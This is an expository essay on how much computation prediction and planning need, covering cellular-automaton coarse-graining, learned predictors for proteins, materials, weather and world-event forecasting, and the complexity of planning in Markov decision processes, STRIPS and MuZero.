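Fernando Rosas and colleagues compare coarse descriptions to software in *Software in the natural world* (2024). A programmer can predict what a program will do from its variables, without knowing the voltages in the chip. Rosas and colleagues ask when a natural system has a level of description that is self-contained in this way.

A coarse process is informationally closed if, once we know its own history, the detailed history doesn't improve our predictions of its future. The coarse process may still be random, as long as the details don't help predict the randomness. For any process, we can group all the histories that lead to the same predictions and treat each group as one state of a machine. This is the smallest machine that predicts the process as well as possible. The coarse process is computationally closed if we can build its machine by merging states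 of the detailed process's machine. Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure implies computational closure, and use this to arrange the self-contained levels of a system in a hierarchy.

One of their examples, for Rules 60 and 150, is parity, which records whether the number of 1s is even or odd. Under Rule 150, a cell becomes the exclusive-or of itself and its two neighbours. After two steps, cell i holds a_(i−2) ⊕ a_i ⊕ a_(i+2), because the other terms cancel. If b_k is the parity of the kth pair of cells, then after two steps it becomes b_(k−1) ⊕ b_k ⊕ b_(k+1), so the parities also follow Rule 150.

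Parity is a perfect summary here, but someone who looked only for averages would miss it, because changing one cell barely alters the average of a large block but always flips its parity. Closure alone doesn't make a summary useful, however, since a variable that never changes is also closed.

### The cost of finding a coarse description

A good coarse description can reduce the computation needed for every later prediction, but finding one can take a huge amount of computation. A block of N binary cells has 2^N possible patterns, so there are 2^(2^N) ways to assign 0 or 1 to each pattern. For blocks of seven cells, this is about 3.4 × 10^38. Trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 10^28 years.

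Song and Grochow describe a faster method in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020). Their program chooses the coarse value of one pattern at a time, works out which other values this forces, and backtracks as soon as it finds a contradiction. For blocks of four cells, this took about 80 million comparisons instead of 17 billion. A laptop could then search every pair of elementary automata for blocks of up to seven cells. The search found 56 new pairs in which one automaton is a coarse version of the other, all with blocks of five or six cells.

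The work still grew about tenfold with each extra cell, though in one case a lucky choice of which pattern to try first reduced the search to 60 comparisons. Song and Grochow show that the problem belongs to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be exponentially long, but they don't know whether it is among the hardest in that class. They also leave open how to prove that one automaton is not a coarse version of another at any block size.

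Scientists rarely search this way. Robert Boyle found the relation between the pressure and volume of a gas by experiment in the 17th century, long before anyone had good evidence for molecules. He looked for quantities that predict each other, which doesn't require knowing the detailed rule. But a relation found this way may fail under new conditions or actions, as happened with total cholesterol when different diets raised it.

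### Chaos that reaches the coarse scale

Leaving out chaotic details does no harm when we predict the pressure of a gas, because their effects on the pressure cancel out. It does more harm if those effects grow until they change the summary. In the earlier example of repeated doubling, a summary that keeps only the first ten binary digits can't predict all ten digits after one step, because the new tenth digit was the eleventh, which the summary left out.

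Choosing a different summary with a finite number of values wouldn't help either. If a fixed rule determined each value from the previous one, the values would eventually repeat in a cycle. But doubling mixes the numbers so thoroughly that any such summary gives the same value to almost every number. A rule that draws each new digit at random would still give the right frequencies.

Rule 30, which looks so random that Mathematica used it to generate random numbers, may be a similar case. *Computational Hierarchy of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2021) reports that after a 2015 search by Witold Dzwinel and Krzysztof Magiera, the only elementary automata without a known coarse version were Rules 30 and 45 and their close relatives. These rules also seem unable to imitate any other elementary automaton. This fits the idea that the most chaotic rules have no coarse version, but computers have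 only searched small blocks.

The weather lies between the gas and the doubling example. A model with a coarse grid can't represent individual storm clouds, so forecasters estimate their average effect from the temperature and humidity in each grid square. This works until differences between clouds spread to the large weather systems through the butterfly effect. Coarse descriptions of people could fail in the same way if chaos in neurons affects decisions.

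A coarse description of a chaotic system can sometimes stay correct. Israeli and Goldenfeld give the example of a system that settles into one of two separate regions and moves chaotically within it. A description that records only the region leaves out the chaotic path and can remain correct indefinitely. But if tiny differences in the starting state decide which region the system enters, as on the pinball table with two groups of disks, a coarse description of the start gives only a probability for each region.

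## Predictors learned from data

A coarse description reduces the computation in each step, but someone has to find the description and then apply its rule step by step. Machine learning can avoid both tasks by using many past cases to fit a formula that predicts the outcome directly from the starting conditions.

Suppose the council's engineers have a simulation of the river that takes an hour to turn rainfall, tide and sluice settings into the highest water level in the town. They run it 10,000 times with different inputs and store each input x_i with its result y_i. They then fit a neural network, which is a formula f_θ with a large set of adjustable numbers θ. Training looks for numbers that make the average squared error as small as possible:

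(1/n) Σ_i (f_θ(x_i) − y_i)²

A trained network might make a new prediction in a millisecond, because the number of multiplications depends on the size of the network and not on how many time steps a simulation would take.

To get this speed, the engineers must first run the simulation 10,000 times, which would take one machine about 14 months. The network therefore saves computation overall only if they use it for more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer, it could still be worth having if they need answers within minutes during a storm. When no simulation is good enough, the training data have to come from experiments or historical records, which can cost far more.

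None of this contradicts the hardness results, because the network's answers are approximate and can be badly wrong for unusual inputs. The engineers can estimate how often that happens by testing the network on runs they left out of training. Testing on 18,400 such runs would give the share of bad answers to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, according to the sampling formula for Bayesian networks. But the estimate applies only to inputs that arise in the same way as the test inputs, so it doesn't cover rain heavier than in any of the runs or a barrier that the simulation didn't include.

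### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and much of what it does depends on that shape. The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated in 1969 that a chain of 150 amino acids could fold into about 10^300 shapes. Trying them at a billion billion a second would take about 10^282 seconds, but proteins usually fold within seconds, and many within milliseconds. Levinthal concluded that interactions between nearby parts of the chain guide the folding, and that it isn't a random search.

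Finding a protein's best fold is hard in the worst case, even in a simple model. In the HP model, each amino acid either repels water (H) or doesn't (P), and the chain lies on a grid without crossing itself. The best fold has the most pairs of H's that are neighbours on the grid but not along the chain. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding it is NP-hard on a cubic grid, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a square grid. If a worse fold is acceptable, a fast method that William Hart and Sorin Istrail had already found gets about three-eighths of the maximum number of such pairs on the cubic grid.

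The proofs concern arbitrary chains, but evolution has favoured natural proteins that fold easily, because a protein that couldn't fold quickly would be of little use to a cell.

AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment. The network also uses the sequences of related proteins from other species. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes together with a compensating mutation in the other, so pairs that change together are probably close to each other in the folded protein. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a contest to predict structures that biologists had determined but not yet published. Its median error in the position of the backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the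 next best entrant's was 2.8 ångströms.

AlphaFold 2 predicts the structure of a chain of 384 amino acids in about a minute on one graphics chip, once it has the related sequences. Its training data took decades to collect, and repeating the experiments behind it would cost about 17 billion dollars, based on a common estimate of about 100,000 dollars per structure.

Predicting how a drug-like molecule binds to a protein is harder. AlphaFold 3 (2024) placed the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position in about three-quarters of cases on one standard test. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, also predicts how strongly the molecule binds. In its developers' tests, its predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with measured binding strengths, about the same as those of a widely used physical simulation that needs a thousand times the computation.

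These averages include many proteins that resemble ones in the training data. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues collected 2,600 structures published after the training cutoff of AlphaFold 3 and similar models. The models did well when the binding site resembled one they had been trained on, and much worse when it didn't. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, said that its new system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest of these cases, but outsiders couldn't check the claim because the company had not released the system. As of 2026, predicting the shape of a single natural protein with many known relatives is usually routine, but predictions of binding to an unfamiliar site still need to be checked in a laboratory.

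### Molecules and materials

To simulate how atoms move, chemists need the force on each atom at every moment. An exact quantum calculation is infeasible even for a pair of sodium and chlorine atoms, so they usually use density functional theory (DFT), an approximation that works with the overall density of the electrons. Its computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, so a system ten times as large takes about a thousand times as long.

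A learned force field replaces the DFT calculation with a neural network. It typically adds up an energy for each atom that depends only on the atoms within a few ångströms, and the slope of the total energy gives the forces:

E = Σ_i E_θ(surroundings of atom i), F_i = −∂E/∂r_i

Here r_i is the position of atom i. Doubling the number of atoms only doubles the computation, because each atom has a limited number of close neighbours. This scaling assumes that distant atoms have little effect on each other. Electric charges act over longer distances, so the assumption can fail for them.

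The training set OMol25, which Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released in 2025, contains more than 100 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. Producing it took 6 billion processor-hours, or nearly 700,000 years on a single processor core. The laboratory said force fields trained on such data can match DFT while running 10,000 times faster. These force fields also reproduce DFT's errors, because they are trained on its results.

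Bowen Deng and colleagues found that three general-purpose force fields for materials consistently underestimated how steeply the energy rises when atoms are further from their resting positions, as they are near a surface or a defect. The training data mostly showed atoms close to those positions. Adding even one DFT calculation of the right kind to the training data could remove much of the error, but someone had to know that it was needed.

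A simulation with a learned force field still has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10^−15 seconds), so following a protein for a millisecond takes about 10^12 steps, or 32 years at a thousand steps a second. Microsoft's BioEmu (2025), trained partly on more than 200 milliseconds of simulated protein motion, avoids these steps. It generates thousands of shapes an hour on one graphics chip, in roughly the proportions in which the protein would adopt them. It doesn't predict the order in which the protein passes through them.

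### Weather forecasts in use

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a learned model alongside its physical one since February 2025. In July 2025 it added a learned ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the outcome is. ECMWF said the learned ensemble was up to 20% more accurate than the physical one on some measures, ran more than ten times faster and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

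Those savings apply to making a forecast, not to producing the training data. Learned models train on records such as ERA5, which relies on a physical model, and ECMWF still uses its physical model to estimate the state from which each forecast starts. Chaos also still limits how far ahead learned models can forecast.

Because dangerous weather is rare, a model can also forecast it badly and still have a good average score. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three learned ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. They tested Google DeepMind's GenCast and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 on storms from 2021 to 2023, then an updated GenCast and DeepMind's newer FGN on storms from 2025. Each model made about 50 forecasts per storm, up to 15 days ahead. At each forecast time, the researchers smoothed each model's predicted positions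 into a probability density and scored the model by the density at the storm's real position.

| Learned model | Storms from | Share of storms on which it beat the physical ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 2021–2023 | 58% |
| GenCast | 2021–2023 | 68% |
| GenCast, updated | 2025 | 78% |
| FGN | 2025 | about 90% |

FGN gave the real positions of the 2025 storms about 2.5 times the probability density that the physical ensemble did, as a geometric mean. These figures exclude storms that any of the models often failed to produce, which removed 12 of the 53 storms from 2025. They also exclude cyclones that a model predicted but that never formed.

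The learned models did worse on storm strength. FGN and GenCast both tended to underestimate the strongest winds in the 2025 storms, while the physical ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. ERA5 makes cyclone winds too weak, and further training on ECMWF's more recent data didn't fully correct this in either model. FGN would therefore be more useful for planning an evacuation, which depends mainly on where the storm goes, than for choosing the height of a sea wall, which depends on the winds.

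A model with lower overall error can still predict peak winds less accurately. On the earlier storms, GenCast's overall error around the cyclones was 3–5% lower than FourCastNet 3's for most of the first nine days, but GenCast underestimated peak winds by more for about the first six days.

*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons (2025)* reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 more accurately overall than physical models did, but less accurately for the rare storms that turned sharply, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

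Some models save more computation than others. Chalumeau and colleagues used more than 6,000 hours on high-end graphics chips to run GenCast and FourCastNet 3 on 125 storms, or about half an hour on one chip for each 15-day forecast.

### Forecasting world events

Nobody has a physical model of elections or oil prices, so forecasters of world events rely on evidence and judgment. Language models can now do much of this work. They learned from huge amounts of text, and forecasting systems built on them also search for recent news before giving a probability.

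ForecastBench compares such systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for information and combines the forecasts of several language models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

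The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and uses statistics to extend the comparison to later questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares AI systems with superforecasters' past performance instead of their current forecasts. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute accepts that the comparison grows less reliable with time and has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

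Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises another problem. Forecasters on ForecastBench receive the current market price with each market question, so they could copy it. Of the forecasters with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none did better once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Some of the accuracy on these questions therefore comes from the people who set the prices.

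The forecasting website Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters more directly. A team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of p/q, where p is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and q is the probability the professionals gave it. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

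| Tournament | Bots' score against the professionals | Clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In spring 2026 the professionals scored better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but when the bots won, they often won by a larger margin. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' tiny lead that summer could easily have been luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

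On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to the public, for the first time, as the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours, using about $2,000 worth of data and computing. The article notes that the people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The Metaculus comparison with professionals is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the best AI systems are now about level with skilled people on questions that resolve within a few months.

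*Tetlock Among the Machines* attributes much of this to speed. An AI system can do a week's research in half an hour, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, so it can look up how often similar events have happened when a person would have to rely on judgment. A superforecast can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an answer in ten minutes.

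### Looking further ahead

Forecasts of world events are less accurate the further ahead they are made, but they have no agreed limit like the two weeks for weather forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet (2025)* tested language models on prediction-market questions and found that their forecasts generally improved as the event approached. Some models beat the market further ahead, but the market was more accurate than the models just before the outcome because it reacted faster to news.

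Skill can partly offset the difficulty of predicting further ahead. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. In a chaotic system, by contrast, a large gain in precision extends the forecast by only a fixed amount of time.

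AI systems have hardly been tested on forecasting years ahead. The Cup covers four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed out in spring 2026 that most of the ForecastBench questions with known answers were about the near future. Testing on old questions would be quicker, but a language model may have already read what happened.

### Events stronger than any in the training data

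A learned predictor can pass every ordinary test and still fail on an extreme event. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this by training two versions of the weather model FourCastNet, one on all the weather in ERA5 from 1979 to 2015 and the other on the same data without cyclones of category 3 or above (winds of at least 178 kilometres an hour). They then used both to forecast category 5 cyclones (at least 252 kilometres an hour) from 2018 to 2023.

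The two versions were about equally accurate on global weather overall, but the version trained without strong cyclones forecast the category 5 storms as much too weak. It had not learned from weak storms how strong ones behave. A physical model has less trouble with this because the same equations apply to weak and strong storms.

Other versions were trained on data that left out strong cyclones in only one ocean basin, and they showed some skill at forecasting strong cyclones in that basin. The same group later found that GraphCast had predicted Dubai's extreme rainfall of April 2024 eight days ahead, although the storm brought twice as much rain as any in that region in the training data. They attributed this to similar storms in the training data from other regions. A model can apparently apply a pattern learned in one place to another more easily than it can extend the pattern to stronger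 events.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. ECMWF's physical model forecast these records better than the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. The learned models underestimated how extreme the records would be, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the old record by a wider margin. Chalumeau and colleagues' better results for FGN are consistent with this, because the storms they used were new but not necessarily stronger than those in the training data.

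A learned model can reduce the computation needed to study rare events with a physical model. The method in *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather (2025)* starts many runs of a physical climate model and uses a learned model to predict which are likely to produce a heatwave. It copies those runs, drops many of the others, and corrects the final probabilities for this selection. This reduced the computation needed by a factor of 30 to 300. The physical model still generates the heatwaves, so errors in the learned model's predictions mostly waste computation.

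Forecasts of world events can fail similarly when the past is a poor guide. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes how people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. For example, top forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly, which works badly if that rate is rising quickly. Some experts see no special problem, because the errors about AI are connected and may amount to a single piece of bad luck.

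### Forecasts and interventions

A predictor that is accurate on familiar cases may still not answer a causal query. If the council trained a network on the records of the 1,000 towns, and the only input was whether each town had a barrier, the network would learn that towns with barriers flood more often. That is a correct forecast for a town about which nothing else is known, but it would be wrong as advice on whether to build a barrier, because it ignores the kind of river.

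The same problem affects forecasts of events. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. A bad economy could cause them to win, so the answer might be yes even if their policies do no harm. People at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested asking an AI system for a forecast under every combination of other relevant factors, then comparing cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, which an AI system could work through with little computation, though a human forecaster would be exhausted.

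This is back-door adjustment with forecasts in place of records, so someone still has to choose the right factors to adjust for. Business confidence after the election, for example, would be a wrong choice because the election affects it.

It is unclear how good AI systems are at conditional forecasts. When the institute tested them in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI systems were still behind superforecasters on conditional questions in 2026.

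Hidden common causes are less of a problem for weather models, because their input describes the whole atmosphere at one moment, and what the air does next doesn't depend on how it got into that state. We can therefore change the input and see what the model predicts. Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam did this with Pangu-Weather in 2024, for example by adding a steady source of heat in the tropics or a weak disturbance that could grow into a hurricane. The model's forecasts largely matched what physical theory predicts, even though some of these situations were unlike any in its training data.

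Slower changes are harder to predict. Fabrizio Falasca argued in 2025 that a learned climate model can reproduce the climate's normal statistics and still respond wrongly to an external change, such as extra heating. In his experiments, getting the response right depended on choosing a suitable coarse description and accounting for the processes it left out.

Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill ran a similar test on AlphaFold 3 and three other models that predict how molecules bind to proteins. They replaced the amino acids around a binding site with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds the molecule in place. The models mostly still placed the molecule there. When the researchers filled the site with a bulky amino acid instead, some predictions had overlapping atoms. The models had apparently learned where the molecule usually sits in proteins of that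 family, which is enough to predict natural structures but not the effect of a change to the protein.

A causal forecast about the real world is hard to check because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times, then compare the true effect with an AI system's forecast. The game is far simpler than the real world, but it could show whether a system that forecasts well also predicts the effects of actions well.

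## Planning among exponentially many courses of action

Even if the council had a predictor that gave the exact result of any plan without any computation, it would still have to choose which plans to check. If a sluice keeper picks one of ten settings each day for 20 days, there are 10^20 possible sequences, and checking a billion of them every second would take about 3,200 years. A planner therefore has to find a good sequence while checking only a tiny fraction of them.

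### Working backwards from the last day

Many sequences of actions lead to the same state. Suppose the keeper looks after one reservoir, whose level we record as one of 1,000 values. Tomorrow's level depends only on today's level, the sluice setting and chance. If two sequences produce the same level on day 12, the best way to continue is the same for both, so we only need to work it out once.

A model of this kind is called a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a reward R(s, a). The best expected total reward with h days left is

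V_h(s) = max_a [R(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_(h−1)(s′)]

where V_0 is zero. Starting with the last day and working back to the first takes 20 × 1,000 × 10 × 1,000 = 200 million multiplications. A laptop can do this in about a second, and the result includes the best setting for every level on every day.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis note in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that this problem can be solved in polynomial time, whether or not the number of steps is limited. They proved that it is P-complete, like predicting Rule 110, so splitting the work among many processors probably can't speed it up much.

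But the time is polynomial in the number of states. If the keeper's model has 100 yes-or-no variables, it has 2^100 states, and even a list of the best action for each state would be too long to write down. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that for some very compact descriptions of a model, no algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the description's length, whether or not P = NP.

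### Compactly described actions

Planning can be just as hard when nothing is random. STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, describes a state as a list of statements, each true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the statements it makes true or false. For example, opening the lower sluice might require the pump to be running, and make "the lower sluice is open" true and "the field is dry" false.

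Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. Deciding this takes only a small amount of memory, even though the shortest plan may have exponentially many steps. If 100 true-or-false facts describe each state, no plan needs more than 2^100 steps. To check whether a plan that long leads from state A to state B, we can try every possible halfway state M and check whether plans half as long lead from A to M and from M to B. Halving the length 100 times brings it down to a single step. We only have to remember about 300 facts at a time for each of the 100 levels, though the running time is astronomical.

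Bylander showed that planning is at least as hard as any problem a computer with limited memory can solve. The proof turns each possible step of such a computer into an action, so that a plan exists exactly when the computer reaches its accepting state. A fast general planner could therefore be used to predict the outcome of any such computation quickly.

The problem is still PSPACE-complete even if each action has only two preconditions, both requiring a fact to be true, and two effects. It is also PSPACE-complete if each action has one effect and any number of preconditions, or one precondition and any number of effects. If actions can only make facts true, a plan never needs more steps than there are facts, and the problem is only NP-complete.

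Bylander found three restrictions that make it easy:

- Every action has a single effect, and its preconditions only require facts to be true.
- Every action has at most one precondition, and the number of goals is limited.
- No action has any preconditions.

A slightly modified version of the blocks world, a standard puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, meets the first restriction. We can always put every block on the table and then build the stacks we want. Finding the shortest plan is harder. If actions have no preconditions and each achieves up to three goals, we can easily tell whether a plan exists, but finding the fewest actions that achieve every goal is NP-hard.

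Bylander called the results discouraging for planners meant to work in any domain. They matter less to an agent that can accept a plan slightly worse than the best. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, is NP-hard. Yet the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that by 2007 a known route through 1,904,711 cities was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible route.

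### Acting without seeing the whole state

If the keeper doesn't know the true state of the river, a strategy has to specify an action for every possible series of readings. One yes-or-no reading a day for 20 days gives about a million possible series.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best strategy is PSPACE-complete when the state is only partly observed and the number of steps is limited. They also showed that unlimited computing before the first step probably wouldn't help, because carrying out the best strategy could still require too much memory or computation. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that the problem becomes NP^PP-complete if we consider only strategies with a short description, which is probably easier but still intractable in the worst case. If two keepers each see only their own stretch of river and can't talk, finding their best joint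 strategy is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

With no limit on the number of steps, the partly observed problem becomes undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always decide whether some plan reaches a goal with probability above a given threshold. A longer plan than those already checked might still do better, and there is no general rule for when to stop searching.

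An agent that cares less about later rewards can avoid most of this difficulty. Suppose each day's reward is at most 1 and counts for 90% as much as the day before's. All rewards after day 66 are together worth less than 0.01, so planning 66 days ahead gives an answer accurate to within 0.01. It remains undecidable whether the exact optimum exceeds a threshold, but few decisions depend on knowing that.

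### Sparse sampling

Working backwards requires computing a value for every state, including states the agent will never visit. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) describes a method that plans only from the current state. The method needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state.

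For each of k actions, the method runs the simulator C times from the current state. It does the same from each state it reaches, and continues to depth H. Then it works back up this tree. The estimated value of an action is

Q_h(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (average of V_(h−1) over the C sampled next states)

where γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the example above, and V_h(s) is the largest Q_h(s, a) over the actions. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, observes what happens, and plans again from the new state.

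The tree has about (kC)^H branches, however many states the river has. Like the number of runs in forward sampling, C depends on the required accuracy, not the size of the model. Planning four days ahead, with ten actions and five samples of each, takes about 50^4 = 6.25 million simulator calls. Planning twenty days ahead would take about 10^34, which is more than the 10^20 possible action sequences, because the method also has to allow for different random outcomes.

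The proven guarantee requires far more computation. Suppose there are ten actions, γ = 0.9, rewards are at most 1, and the strategy may lose up to a tenth of the highest possible total. The formulas in the proof then require 79 steps and about 6 × 10^10 samples of each action at every state in the tree, or roughly 10^930 branches. Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the work, such as taking fewer samples further from the root, which reduces the running time to about its square root. They also suggest replacing the zeros at the ends of the branches with estimates of how good those states are.

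No method that relies only on a simulator can avoid exponential growth. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a tree in which the agent goes left or right at each of H steps, and one randomly chosen end point has a prize. Simulating other paths doesn't reveal where the prize is, so any planner needs about 2^H calls to find it. Opening a combination lock poses the same problem, but adjusting a reservoir's level usually doesn't, because a small error in the setting has only a small effect on the result.

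An agent can also search through simple rules instead of sequences of actions. The council might consider 1,000 rules of the form "open the sluice when the level passes x". By the error formula for sampling, about 53,000 runs per rule would be enough to estimate every rule's chance of a flood to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence. A million rules would need only about 88,000 runs each, and the rules can share the same simulated storms. *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng) extends this idea to partly observed problems and to infinite sets of strategies, provided the set isn't too complex. The search finds a nearly best rule from the set, so it is useful only if the set contains a good one.

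### Subgoals

Dividing a plan into parts can save far more computation. If a 20-step plan consists of four independent five-step parts, each part has 10^5 possible sequences, so a planner has to check 4 × 10^5 in all instead of 10^20.

This assumes that we know where each part should end. Suppose instead that there are 100 possible milestones after each of the first three parts. We search five steps ahead from the starting state and from each milestone. That makes 301 searches of 10^5 sequences, or about 3 × 10^7 sequences in total, which is still a tiny fraction of 10^20. We can then work backwards through the milestones to find the best route.

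The parts must affect each other only through the milestones. If the first part of a plan to pump out the town uses up the diesel, a milestone that records only the water level makes the second part look possible when it isn't. Adding the fuel level to the milestone fixes this but increases the number of milestones. A coarse description has to meet the same requirement.

Some subgoals also interfere with each other. For example, after solving one face of a Rubik's cube, a person has to disturb it to solve the next. Bylander cites work by Richard Korf on when an agent can achieve subgoals in some order without undoing earlier ones, and by Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang on when an agent can always fill in the details of an abstract plan. When neither condition holds, the planner may complete several parts before finding that the remaining one is impossible, and have to go back.

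### Plans as logical formulas

Solvers for the satisfiability problem can often find plans in huge search spaces. To use one, we choose a number of steps T and create a yes-or-no variable for each fact at each moment and each action at each step. With 100 facts, ten actions and 20 steps, this makes 2,300 variables. The clauses of the formula require that:

- the initial facts hold at the start and the goals at the end
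- an action happens only if its preconditions hold, and its effects hold afterwards
- a fact changes only if some action changed it

A setting of the variables that satisfies the formula is a plan. If there isn't one, we increase T and try again. Fixing T also limits the difficulty, because the problem is in NP if T is at most polynomial in the size of the description. Only problems that need longer plans can fall outside NP.

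The solver saves work by learning from failure. If it finds that its first three actions make the goal impossible, it adds a clause that forbids this combination, which rules out all 10^17 ways of continuing. Often it finds that one of the three actions is enough to make the goal impossible, so the clause forbids that action alone and rules out even more plans.

In 2012 Jussi Rintanen reported solving planning problems whose formulas had millions of variables. The problems came from standard planning competitions, so their formulas have more regular structure than arbitrary ones. The basic method also assumes that we know the initial state and exactly what each action will do, so it suits scheduling aircraft on a runway better than managing a river in uncertain weather.

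### MuZero

Experience of similar problems can also guide a search. DeepMind's MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues described in 2019, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games. It plans with a model it learned rather than with the rules of the game.

MuZero consists of three neural networks. The first turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and estimates which moves are promising and what the final result will be. Training compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the predicted results with what happened later in the game, and the suggested moves with those rated highest by a search. A hidden state need not contain enough information to redraw the board or screen, so it can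 omit a moving background that never affects the score.

Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, but MuZero explored only 800 continuations for each move. It used the suggested moves to choose which branches to try, and the estimated results allowed it to stop long before the end of the game, as Kearns and colleagues had recommended. It played at least as well as AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that uses the game's real rules in its search.

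Such learned estimates can be badly wrong in unusual positions. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program similar in design to AlphaZero. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by steering it into rare positions that it misjudged, although human amateurs could easily beat their program.

A model that predicts only what matters for one purpose may also be useless for another. Jinke He and colleagues found in 2023 that MuZero's model was less accurate at evaluating ways of playing that differed from those it had learned from. If the council trained a similar system only to prevent floods, its hidden states might not record whether the fish survive.

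### Acting, observing and replanning

The keeper can choose one setting each day, after taking a new reading of the river and comparing the 1,000 possible sequences of settings for the next three days. Over 20 days, this makes 20,000 comparisons. Engineers control chemical plants this way. The planning horizon still has to be long enough. If emptying the reservoir takes a week, a keeper who looks only three days ahead will start too late.

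Replanning also reduces how far ahead the agent must predict, even in a chaotic system. In the earlier example, a number doubles at each step and loses its whole-number part. If it starts at exactly 1/3, it alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 forever, but an initial error of 0.001 destroys the pattern within about ten steps.

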